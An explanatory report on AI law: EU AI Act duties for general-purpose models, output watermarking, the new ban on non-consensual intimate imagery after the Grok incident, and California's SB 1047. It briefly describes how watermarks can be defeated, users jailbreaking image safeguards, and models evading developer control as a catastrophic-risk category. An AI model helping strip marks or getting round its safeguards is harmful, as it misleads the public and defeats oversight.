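In practice, most providers will determine whether they are covered by counting the operations used in training. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A single chip performing 400 trillion operations a second would need almost 800 years to reach that number. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model should be exempt. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.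 The Commission describes the threshold as under review in *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

Providers of free and open-source models don't have to keep the technical documents if they publish the model's parameters and don't charge for it. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. They lose the exemption if the model has systemic risk. Providers of models that reached the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

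### The duties sorted by kind

| Duty | Kind | What would prove a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including test results, for the AI Office (Art. 53(1)(a)) | Process duty | Missing or outdated documents |
| Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits (Art. 53(1)(b)) | Process duty | Missing or uninformative documents |
| Put in place a policy to comply with EU copyright law (Art. 53(1)(c)) | Process duty, with a best-efforts element | No policy, or outdated tools for detecting which authors have opted out |
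| Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content (Art. 53(1)(d)) | Process duty | No summary, or a vague one |
| Evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (Art. 55(1)(a)) | Process duty, with a quality standard | Missing, undocumented or outdated tests |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks (Art. 55(1)(b)) | Process duty for the assessment, best efforts for the mitigation | An overlooked risk, or measures that fall short |
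| Track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay (Art. 55(1)(c)) | Process duty | A late or missing report |
| Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure (Art. 55(1)(d)) | Best-efforts duty | Protection below an adequate level |

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models. *Article 53* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the documents that the Office can request to include the results of the model's evaluation. It sets no minimum result, so a provider that records a poor result can still comply in full. The duty for adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, is likewise to run and document the tests.

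The word "mitigate" is harder to classify. Mitigating a risk means reducing it, but Article 55 doesn't specify by how much. A provider whose safeguards cut the chance that a criminal gets useful help with a cyberattack from 40% to 38% has mitigated the risk in the dictionary sense. The duty only makes sense if there is some level the measures have to reach.

The cybersecurity duty requires the provider to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", as quoted by the German data protection firm DATUREX. This is less strict than the verb "ensure" may suggest, because the provider doesn't have to guarantee that nobody steals the model. Under the reasoning in the Bulgarian data protection case, a theft by unusually capable hackers wouldn't by itself show that the provider's security was inadequate. However, the Bulgarian agency had to prove that its security was adequate, and Article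 55 doesn't expressly place that burden on the provider.

### How a provider gets from a framework to a launch

Article 55 leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed the code. A provider that doesn't sign has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

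Suppose a provider is training a model that is getting good at breaking into computer networks. Under the Code, the provider first writes a safety framework that sets out how it will assess severe risks, who is responsible for them and which safeguards it will need as the model improves. The framework must also estimate when the provider's models will reach the next level of risk. The provider must approve the framework internally at least two weeks before launch and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.

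The framework also contains the provider's own criteria for acceptable risk, which include risk tiers. For hacking, a provider might put a model that can attack an undefended test network in tier 1, and a model that can break into a well-defended company in tier 2. The tiers must be measurable, depend on what the model can do, and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. The Code doesn't set the boundaries between tiers.

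Next, the provider identifies the risks and writes scenarios for each. Four risks are compulsory: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The provider then evaluates the model with methods that are at least state of the art, including open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. It must estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, but the Code allows a word such as "moderate" instead of a number.

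The provider then compares the results with its criteria, leaving a safety margin. The margin must allow for tests that understate what the model can do and for safeguards that users bypass. If the provider finds the risks acceptable, it may go ahead. If not, it must take steps such as restricting or withholding the model and adding safeguards, and then assess it again.

The provider must also give the AI Office a Model Report by the day of the launch. The report must contain a detailed justification for accepting the risks, the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Code does not include a step for the AI Office to approve the report. A provider acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version first. By contrast,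 a Chinese provider seems to need a completed filing before it can offer its service to the public.

After launch, the provider monitors how people use the model and gives independent evaluators free access to it. It generally updates the report on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also report serious incidents. The first report is due within two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. So if the paracetamol answer put the child in hospital with serious liver damage, a signatory would have to report it to the AI Office within fifteen days of learning that its model was involved, even though giving the answer did not itself breach Article 55.

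### Who decides whether a risk is acceptable?

The central sentence of the Code, in Measure 4.2, allows signatories to proceed only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable". Because the provider makes that determination, the sentence read on its own imposes a process duty that the provider controls. A company that follows every step and honestly reaches the wrong conclusion has complied with it. Each signatory sets its own pass mark, like the American meat plant that sets its own contamination limits, whereas China's standards bodies set the 90% pass mark for everyone.

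Other passages are more demanding. When risks aren't acceptable, the provider must take "appropriate" measures to ensure that those risks "are and will remain acceptable". The tiers must also be appropriate, and the provider must justify how using them keeps the risk acceptable. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary to achieve the purpose of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. So if our provider set its tier 2 threshold at a model that can shut down a national power grid unaided, the AI Office could object that the threshold was far too high, even if the provider had fully complied with it.

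The acceptability rule is therefore best understood as a best-efforts duty carried out through a process in which the provider chooses the criteria and the regulator can challenge them. It isn't an outcome guarantee, because a disaster wouldn't by itself prove a breach. The Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The regulator has little to compare the criteria with. The glossary defines "best practice" as what providers of these models accept as best, and there are only a few such providers. If they all set generous limits, a generous limit will look normal. A provider can also change its own limits later. It must record how and why it changed the framework and show the new version to the AI Office, but the Code doesn't require it to ask permission.

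Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act, however. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms in its recitals that codes of practice give no presumption of conformity. Under Article 55 of the Act, providers would get that presumption by complying with a harmonised European standard. The Commission could therefore find that a signatory that followed the Code had failed to mitigate a systemic risk, although this would presumably be much easier to argue against a company that had skipped a step.

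### Copyright and the output

The copyright chapter of the Code comes closer to regulating output. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), Measure 1.4 requires signatories to adopt technical safeguards that reduce the risk of their models producing infringing content, and to prohibit infringing uses in their terms of service or, for open-source models, in the documentation.

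Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the first chapter of a recent novel and gets it word for word. Under an outcome guarantee, the copied chapter would prove a breach. The AI Office would have to ask something different under Measure 1.4: what the provider had done to prevent the copying, for example whether it had removed repeated copies of the novel from the training data or screened answers for long copied passages. A provider that had done both could still have met its commitment, even though the chatbot reproduced the chapter. Measure 1.4 therefore imposes a best-efforts duty, and its prohibition adds a small process duty.

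The safeguards must work whether people use the model directly or through another company's product. This is harder for a provider that lets anyone download its model, because downloaders can leave out a separate filter on the answers. The provider would have to rely more on safeguards built in during training.

The rest of the chapter mostly concerns conduct the provider can control. When a provider collects training data from the web, it may not bypass paywalls, and it must obey machine-readable signals from authors and publishers who don't want their work used. Deliberately bypassing a paywall even once breaches the commitment, whether or not any copied text ever appears in an answer.

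The publisher can still sue over the copied chapter under copyright law, and a court may find infringement however good the provider's safeguards were. The Code's best-efforts standard only helps the provider with its duties under the AI Act.

### The rewritten duty on AI literacy

Article 4 of the Act concerns what staff know about AI, and it applies to everyone who provides AI systems or uses them professionally. The EU weakened this duty in July 2026. According to recital 8 of the Digital Omnibus, which explains the change, the old article obliged companies "to ensure AI literacy of their staff". Taken literally, that is a duty of result, and a company would break it if one employee finished the training without understanding that chatbots can make things up.

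The new Article 4 requires companies to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but states that they don't have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". It is more explicit than most statutes in imposing a duty of means rather than a duty of result.

The recital gives several reasons. Stakeholders had reported that a strict duty to ensure sufficient literacy didn't suit every type of company. Data indicated that the duty added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller firms, though the recital gives no figures. The legislature also thought that literacy should be a strategic priority regardless of legal duties and penalties. It did not argue that literacy is impossible to guarantee, as people usually argue about a model's output.

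However, the change was smaller than the recital suggests. Companies already had only a best-efforts duty under the 2024 text, which required them to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of literacy. The amendment removed the words "best extent" and "sufficient level". If a company trains recruiters who use AI to screen job applications by showing them a one-hour video, an inspector could have asked under the old text whether they had learned enough. Under the new text, the inspector can ask whether the video suited their knowledge and the job, but not whether they reached a particular level. This brings the duty closer to a process duty. When Chinese regulators dropped their own guarantee of accuracy, they still required the measures to be "effective".

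### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, and order a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million, or 15% of turnover, for a start-up with a turnover of €100 million.

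The power to test models matters most for the best-efforts duties, because it lets the AI Office independently check the provider's account of a risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the office to request as much access as the provider's own employees have, including to the model's weights (the internal numbers set in training). The office can also make the provider switch off logs that would reveal what the testers were doing. In an emergency, the European Commission can keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding of a breach. Before imposing a fine, it must give the provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

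*The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, on the Commission's website, describes technical compliance dialogues with providers as "a first tool of choice", with formal powers available when dialogue isn't enough. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announces a secure channel for whistleblowers. This could be particularly useful for enforcing process duties, since an employee may know that the company never ran a test it reported.

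The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested, and that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

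The Commission's questions followed the two articles closely. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it asked leading developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. It also wrote about copyright to developers that hadn't published the training-data summary or hadn't answered earlier informal questions. A missing summary is about the easiest breach to establish, because anyone can look for it, but it will take much longer to decide whether a company's protection against theft is "adequate".

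The requests are a step before any formal investigation, as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) explains. A company that ignores one can receive a second, and then be fined if it still does not answer. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about that year's security incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

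Uuk also summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, argue that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, including figures for computing power and evaluation results.

That capacity depends largely on staff. Before the enforcement powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Pour Demain had recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports. The two figures may not cover the same jobs, and Pour Demain campaigns for stronger enforcement, but the gap is large. A recital in the Digital Omnibus states that the Commission should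 give the AI Office enough permanent expert staff, without specifying a number.

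## Where does the EU AI Act still require something of the output itself?

The Act has two main rules on output. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Both rules resemble outcome guarantees but are less strict. Providers only have to make their marks as robust as current technology allows, and the ban does not apply to the provider of a general image generator if its safeguards are good enough.

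### Article 50(2), phrase by phrase

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the rule that providers "shall ensure" that outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The rule covers text, images, audio and video. Read alone, this sentence is an outcome guarantee. If a chatbot tells a parent how much paracetamol to give a child, the provider's compliance depends on whether the answer is marked, not on whether the dose is right.

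The next sentence requires the provider's technical solutions for marking to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", but only as far as is "technically feasible" given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. Grammatically, this limit applies only to those four qualities. A provider could therefore cite the limits of the technology to defend a weak mark, but not to justify leaving the mark out.

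The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define the four qualities. A solution is effective if it detects the provider's own marks and helps people recognise the content as artificial. It is reliable if it does so accurately under normal conditions, and robust if it still does so after someone edits the content or attacks the mark. It is interoperable if it works with other companies' systems.

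"Technically feasible" is an objective test under the guidelines, so a start-up can't argue that it lacks the engineers to add a watermark that other companies already use. It can argue that a particular mark would cost too much for the small benefit it brings, because Article 50(2) mentions cost. A provider doesn't have to adopt a new method while it is still experimental, but it has to adapt once the method is mature and engineers accept it as good practice.

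The guidelines also relax the first sentence of Article 50(2), and this is harder to reconcile with the text. The article has three exceptions: standard editing, changes that don't substantially alter the input, and uses the law authorises for fighting crime. The European Commission adds two more. Strictly technical output that only a limited group of professionals will see, such as an engineering drawing, may need no mark. Fleeting content in a video game may also go unmarked if marking isn't feasible and the players know that AI made it. These exceptions are sensible, but the guidelines don't bind the Court of Justice, which could decide that the word "ensure" rules them out.

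A provider must mark a summary that its system has written, or a photograph from which its system has removed a person in a way that changes the meaning. It doesn't have to mark a translation, a corrected spelling mistake, a black-and-white photograph that its system has coloured, source code or single words.

The duty falls on the provider of the system, who may not have made the model. A restaurant that launches an ordering assistant under its own name can rely on a mark that the model's developer built in, but still has to demonstrate that the mark complies. New systems have had to comply since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026.

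### How software marks and detects content

The simplest mark is metadata, a record attached to the file. The provider's software uses a secret key to calculate a digital signature from the file and the record. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the provider signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. Such a record is very hard to forge, but even a screenshot loses it, because taking one creates a new file without the record.

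An imperceptible watermark is part of the content itself. In a simple version for images, the software changes each pixel's brightness, on a scale of 0 to 255, by +1 or −1 according to a secret pattern. To find the watermark, a detector multiplies each pixel's brightness, measured from the average, by the pattern's value at that pixel and adds up the results. The positive and negative results mostly cancel out in an unmarked image, but a watermark adds one to the total for every pixel.

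Suppose the picture has a million pixels, whose brightness typically varies by 50 steps. The watermark adds 1,000,000 to the total, while the variation in brightness typically moves it by only about 50,000, so the signal is 20 times the noise. If someone crops the picture to a quarter of its size, the signal falls to 250,000 and the noise to 25,000, a ratio of 10, which is still ample for detection.

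However, the detector has to line up the pattern with the picture, so a small rotation can defeat this simple design. Newer systems train a neural network to hide and find patterns that survive common edits. A second AI model that redraws the whole picture is a more serious threat, because the copy may look the same but contain little of the original pattern.

Audio watermarks work in a similar way, through changes too slight for a listener to notice. But compression formats such as MP3 save space by discarding detail that listeners don't notice, so they are likely to remove a well-hidden mark.

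To mark text, the software has to influence the model's choice of words, because there are no pixels to adjust. In one common method, it uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary into two halves, and makes the words in one half slightly more likely to come next. Ordinary writing draws about 50% of its words from the favoured halves. If marked writing draws 70%, a 200-word answer will contain about 140 favoured words. A human writer would use about 100, give or take about 7, and would almost never reach 140 by chance.

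If a student then rewrites the answer and the favoured share drops to 60%, the detector will find about 120 favoured words, which is suspicious but weak grounds for accusing anyone. Short answers are also difficult to classify, because about 2% of unmarked 25-word texts would contain 18 or more favoured words, roughly as many as a marked text of that length. Facts are even harder to mark, because the software can't steer the model away from the only correct dose without making the answer wrong.

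The guidelines treat marking and detection as two separate requirements, so a provider that marks every output but gives people no way to check for the mark is in breach. The detector has to give a result that a person can read. Providers may use their own detectors at first but should move to a shared standard once one exists. Until then, a journalist checking a suspicious photograph may have to try several companies' detectors.

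### What the code asks for, and how well marks survive

Experts have doubted for some time that any one of these techniques is good enough. Hamon, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in a European Commission publication, assessed metadata, watermarking, fingerprinting and detection against four criteria, including robustness to changes in the content. The techniques met the criteria only partially, whether for text, images or audio.

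The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which is voluntary and was finished in June, rests on a similar judgement. According to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), it recognises that no single technique can currently meet all of the Act's requirements, and asks signatories to use at least two layers of marking where necessary. The law firm PLMJ explains that the main layers are signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. A provider can add fingerprinting, which compares content with stored traces of earlier outputs, or keep a log of what its system has generated, but neither is sufficient alone.

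Using both a watermark and signed metadata helps because different edits destroy them. A screenshot removes the metadata but may leave the watermark. Signed metadata still works for a text too short to carry a detectable watermark, as long as the text stays in its original file. Copying a short chatbot answer into an email will probably remove both.

These are expert judgements about whole classes of technique. They don't establish what share of marked pictures a detector still recognises after a crop or a screenshot, and the European Commission sets no minimum share in its guidelines. A provider whose watermark survives 70% of common edits could say that this is the best available, and a regulator would have to find a better method in general use to prove otherwise. The guidelines also allow a provider to use only one technique if that technique meets all four requirements. The provider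 would then have to prove that its mark meets all four, which the code's drafters thought no single mark could do.

A provider isn't in breach merely because a user strips the mark from a picture. Whether a mark survives also depends on online platforms. The guidelines encourage them to preserve marks, but Article 50(2) doesn't require it. A mark doesn't make content lawful. The guidelines give the example of a labelled deepfake that may be child sexual abuse material, which authorities must judge under criminal law regardless of the label.

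### From Grok to the new ban

In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok generated sexualised pictures of women and some children, and posted many of them publicly in reply. X restricted the feature in January, and on 26 January the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

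Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) point out in *Addition to the AI Act* that this law mainly addresses how platforms spread such content. Both work for AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation, and wanted the AI Act to hold the companies behind the generators responsible as well. Grok also made the drafting harder because it is a general chatbot with many lawful uses. A ban on apps that advertise their ability to undress people would have been fairly simple to write.

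Spain proposed adding a ban to the Digital Omnibus, which was already going through the legislature. The Council of the European Union's *(Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026) contains governments' comments from late February. Belgium supported the aim but didn't want the ban to delay the rest of the law. Ireland asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences, and Slovenia warned against duplicating existing EU law. Finland opposed adding prohibitions at that stage because companies needed to know the rules well before August.

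Slaughter and May's *AI Omnibus Update* reports that Parliament's position also included a ban on "nudification" apps. By April the Council and Parliament had both proposed a prohibition, and Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann asked for one that covered only systems without adequate safeguards. They argued that nobody can guarantee users will never get past a safeguard. They also wanted the law to define consent precisely and to make anyone who removes a model's safeguards responsible for the resulting system.

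The text that negotiators agreed on 7 May largely follows that approach. Article 5(1)(ba) covers realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activity, without consent that is "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material. The group also demanded that every app capable of editing images of real people obtain their consent, but the European Parliament and Council mention ways of collecting consent only in a recital (an explanatory passage before the articles), and only for systems intended to make intimate material.

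The final ban also doesn't cover all the pictures involved in the scandal. Many users had asked Grok to put women in bikinis, but Recital 12 excludes partially nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts. A system that only makes such pictures of adults would generally fall outside Article 5, however humiliating the pictures are.

### Two ways for a provider to break the ban

Taken alone, points (ba) and (bb) would ban any system that ever generated the material. A new paragraph 1a limits them to two situations.

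In the first, generating the material is the system's intended purpose. A regulator could prove this from an advertisement or a button labelled "undress this photo", without finding a victim. Safeguards against misuse are no defence, because the provider built the system to make the banned material. This route still allows an app that makes nude pictures of adults with their consent, but under recital 12 the app should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent.

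The second route applies to general systems that meet two conditions. First, the system's design, training or features make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. Second, the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" that outcome and to correct misuse that the provider observes or learns of from others.

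| System | Probable result | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| An app that advertises undressing people in photographs, with no check for consent | Banned | Intended purpose |
| A general chatbot that undresses people whenever users ask in plain words | Banned | Foreseeable, reproducible and without adequate safeguards |
| The same chatbot with well-tested filters, after one user gets past them with an elaborate trick and the provider closes the gap | Lawful | Adequate safeguards, and the provider corrected the misuse |
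| The same chatbot, if the trick spreads online and the provider ignores it for months | Banned | Failure to correct reported misuse |
| A general chatbot that puts adults in bikinis but never reveals intimate parts | Generally outside the ban | No intimate material |

The Act has a separate rule for people who use these systems. It bans use only when a "deployer" acts for the purpose of making the material, so accidental output doesn't count. The definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. A teenager who makes a nude picture of a classmate at home may therefore be committing a crime under national law without breaching Article 5.

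Breaching the ban carries a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky. The maximum for failing to mark output is €15 million or 3%, the same as for breaching the duties on general-purpose models. A company with a turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of up to €1.4 billion under the ban. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two figures applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €140,000 under the ban and €60,000 for missing marks.

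### Does a careful provider break the law if its safeguards fail?

The EU AI Act usually doesn't require anything of the output itself. A provider that never intended its system to make prohibited pictures isn't in breach merely because the system made one. But being careful isn't always enough, because of how recital 12 defines "adequate".

Under the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and also "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material. A provider can meet the first condition, which concerns care, by using the filters, training methods and monitoring that the best companies use. The second condition depends on the results of those measures.

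Suppose a provider adopts every such measure, and the share of deliberate attempts that get a prohibited picture from its image generator falls from 60% to 5%. A user still has about a 64% chance of getting at least one in 20 independent attempts. A regulator could reasonably conclude that the safeguards aren't adequate, even though the provider has been as careful as anyone in the industry. If no better safeguards exist, the provider would have to remove the ability to edit pictures of people or keep the system off the market.

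The ban is stricter than the marking rule in this respect. Article 50(2) excuses the provider when no available technique can make a mark survive a paraphrase, but paragraph 1a doesn't mention technical feasibility.

The provider's best counter-argument is that Recital 14 describes the ban as requiring only "reasonable and adequate" measures from providers of systems with other purposes, which suggests that nobody has to do the impossible. But a measure must be both reasonable and adequate. If the only adequate safeguard would be unreasonably expensive, no safeguard meets both conditions, and on a literal reading the provider can't sell the system. This seems the better reading for a ban on a product, although a court might hesitate to apply it to a general chatbot with millions of lawful users.

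The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, but the recital allows measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A recital can help a court interpret an article but can't override it. Still, a court will probably accept the recital's weaker standard, because no provider can reliably prevent every failure, and the article itself requires providers to correct misuse, which implies that some will occur.

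By the definitions used for the other laws, the second route is a best-efforts duty with a demanding test of effectiveness. It is closer to the "effective measures" that China requires for accuracy than to China's absolute ban on listed content. A provider that never tested its filters would struggle to satisfy the word "demonstrably", because it would have little evidence that they reduced anything. A nude picture made with consent can be identical to one made without it, so the provider of a general chatbot will find it much safer to block all realistic nude pictures of identifiable people than to investigate each request.

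### What about a model that anyone can download?

A hypothetical company publishes the weights of an image model with a small program for running it. The company has removed sexual pictures from the training data, trained the model to refuse requests to undress people, and added a filter that checks each picture before the user sees it. Once people have downloaded the files, the company can't see what they do with them.

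The company might argue that it has released a model and that Article 5 applies only to systems. That argument would be stronger if it had published only the weights, because the Act treats a model as one component of a system, but it has supplied a working program too. Recital 12 also mentions open-source releases in its account of corrective measures, so the legislature evidently expected the ban to apply to some of these releases.

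The result then depends on what counts as a "significant technical modification". If a user can switch off the filter by deleting one line of code, that is hardly significant, and the company can't rely much on the filter. A regulator would test the model without it. The cleaned data and the refusal training may well be adequate if the model still refuses or can't draw a realistic nude body, but the company is probably in breach if the model undresses people at once.

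If someone else retrains the model on thousands of pornographic pictures and publishes the result as an undressing tool, that looks like a significant modification. Whoever publishes the tool under their own name becomes its provider, with an intended purpose that Article 5 bans. The original company has a good defence, but it would be weaker if the retraining took ten minutes on a laptop using instructions the company knew were circulating, because the law doesn't specify whether "significant" refers to the size of the change to the model or the effort of making it.

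Correcting misuse is also harder for this company than for a chatbot's owner, who can change the filter for every user overnight. The publisher of an open model can release a safer version and take down the old files, but can't recall the copies on people's computers. Recital 12 allows for this by requiring only corrective measures that are reasonable given how the provider released the system. It doesn't explicitly make the same allowance for the safeguards needed before release, so a company that plans to publish its weights has more reason to make sure those safeguards work beforehand.

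### Is the standard too vague?

The objections come mainly from groups that agree the harm is serious. In EDRi's joint paper *The AI Omnibus* (2026), nine civil society organisations criticise concepts of intimacy and sexual content as potentially too broad. They warn that companies could respond by blocking too much, which would harm sex workers, consenting adults and access to sexual health information. They also insist that a provider shouldn't be liable simply because someone can jailbreak its system, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards.

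The final text addresses some of these criticisms. Recital 12 lists the body parts that count as intimate and excludes cartoons, works that don't show identifiable people, and medical images such as mammograms made with consent. Recital 14 describes the ban as "closely tailored". For jailbreaking, the ban applies only if the outcome is foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate. EDRi accepts that this distinction is important in theory but remains "cautious". The paper's objection that the emphasis on identifiable people and body parts misses the real issue of consent is less persuasive, because the absence of consent is an express condition of the ban on intimate material.

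The concern that filters will block too much is harder to dismiss. A provider risks a fine of 7% of its turnover if its filter lets too much through, but Article 5 has no penalty for blocking legitimate material such as a breastfeeding guide. China's test at least limits refusals of permitted questions to 5%.

The vaguest words are in the test for safeguards. Neither the article nor the recital specifies how many failures are allowed if a provider is to have "sufficiently" reduced the likelihood, how often an outcome must recur to be "reproducible", or how quickly a provider must correct misuse. A fixed number would be clearer, but it could soon be too lenient as filters improve. The Commission has issued draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, five weeks after the ban took effect. Until it adopts a final version, a provider has to decide whether, for example,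 a 1% failure rate is low enough, and defend that figure if a regulator disagrees.

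## What do US state laws on catastrophic risk require of developers?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models. All three require the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and to report serious incidents. None of them bans a company from releasing a dangerous model unless the company's own framework does. The legislatures of California and New York had first passed bills that banned a release if it created an unreasonable risk of disaster, but California's governor vetoed one and New York's governor negotiated the ban out of the other.

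These laws concern much rarer events than a bad answer from a chatbot. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A chatbot giving the wrong paracetamol dose falls outside this definition, because each case is a separate incident and bad medical advice isn't on the list.

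### How California's first bill changed

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It mainly covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required a developer to determine before training whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A capability was hazardous if it made certain disasters significantly easier to cause, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure.

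A developer that could exclude the possibility had to certify this under penalty of perjury. Otherwise, it could still train the model unless an unreasonable risk remained, but it had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. Lawmakers changed almost all of this scheme over the next six months.

| Version | Central test | Release of a dangerous model | What a shutdown must cover |
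|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | "Reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability, or accept further duties | The developer must "refrain" | All copies and derivatives in a person's custody or control |
| 5 June | Give "reasonable assurance" that there is no hazardous capability, or accept further duties | The developer must "refrain" | Copies held by the developer or the operator of a computing cluster, with an exception for some licensed copies |
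| Committee amendments, 18 June | Further duties for everyone, with a protocol that gives reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk | Prohibited | The model, and derivatives the developer controls |
| Final bill, August | Take "reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk | Prohibited | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |

Under the early June text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The California Chamber of Commerce still called the test impossible, because a company had to decide whether a model was harmless before training it but could find out only by training and testing it. The Chamber called this a "perpetual catch-22". That was a little overstated, since a developer that couldn't give the assurance could still train the model under the heavier duties, but the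 Chamber was right that a developer can't test a model before training it. In its analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also found the provision confusing, and the committee's amendments removed the exemption.

The same amendments made the bill stricter in one respect, by replacing the word "refrain" with a prohibition. The committee had looked up "refrain" in a dictionary and concluded that the bill arguably required developers only to "try their best" not to release a dangerous model.

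The last big change came in August, when "reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care" throughout the bill. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that models can behave in unexpected ways and developers can't foresee every harm. Nathan Calvin, who wrote the overview, was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, so even the bill's supporters had accepted this part of the industry's case. The new wording also borrowed the most common standard in American injury law. A court would have considered four factors, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

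In the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the ban on dangerous releases was stricter than the duty of care. The ban applied if "there is an unreasonable risk", and didn't mention what the developer knew or did. Suppose a developer ran every test that experts recommend, found nothing alarming, and released a model that turned out to give working instructions for a new pathogen. The developer would have taken reasonable care, but the state could still have argued that the release was illegal. The developer could have replied that a risk nobody could detect isn't unreasonable. A court would have had to decide whether the ban imposed a best-efforts duty or something close to an outcome guarantee.

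The shutdown duty stayed in every version of the bill, but lawmakers kept narrowing it. Open-source developers had feared that they would need to build a kill switch into models running on other people's computers. By August, a developer only had to be able to stop training and shut down the copies it controlled. The duty required a definite result rather than reasonable care, but a developer could promise that result because it concerned the developer's own machines. An inspector could have checked compliance by asking for a shutdown drill.

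The August amendments also limited fines to violations that caused harm or created an imminent risk to public safety. For these, California's attorney general could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $200 million, the maximum fines would have been $20 million and $60 million. A developer that never wrote a protocol might have faced a court order, but no fine unless the violation led to such harm or risk.

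### Why Newsom vetoed it
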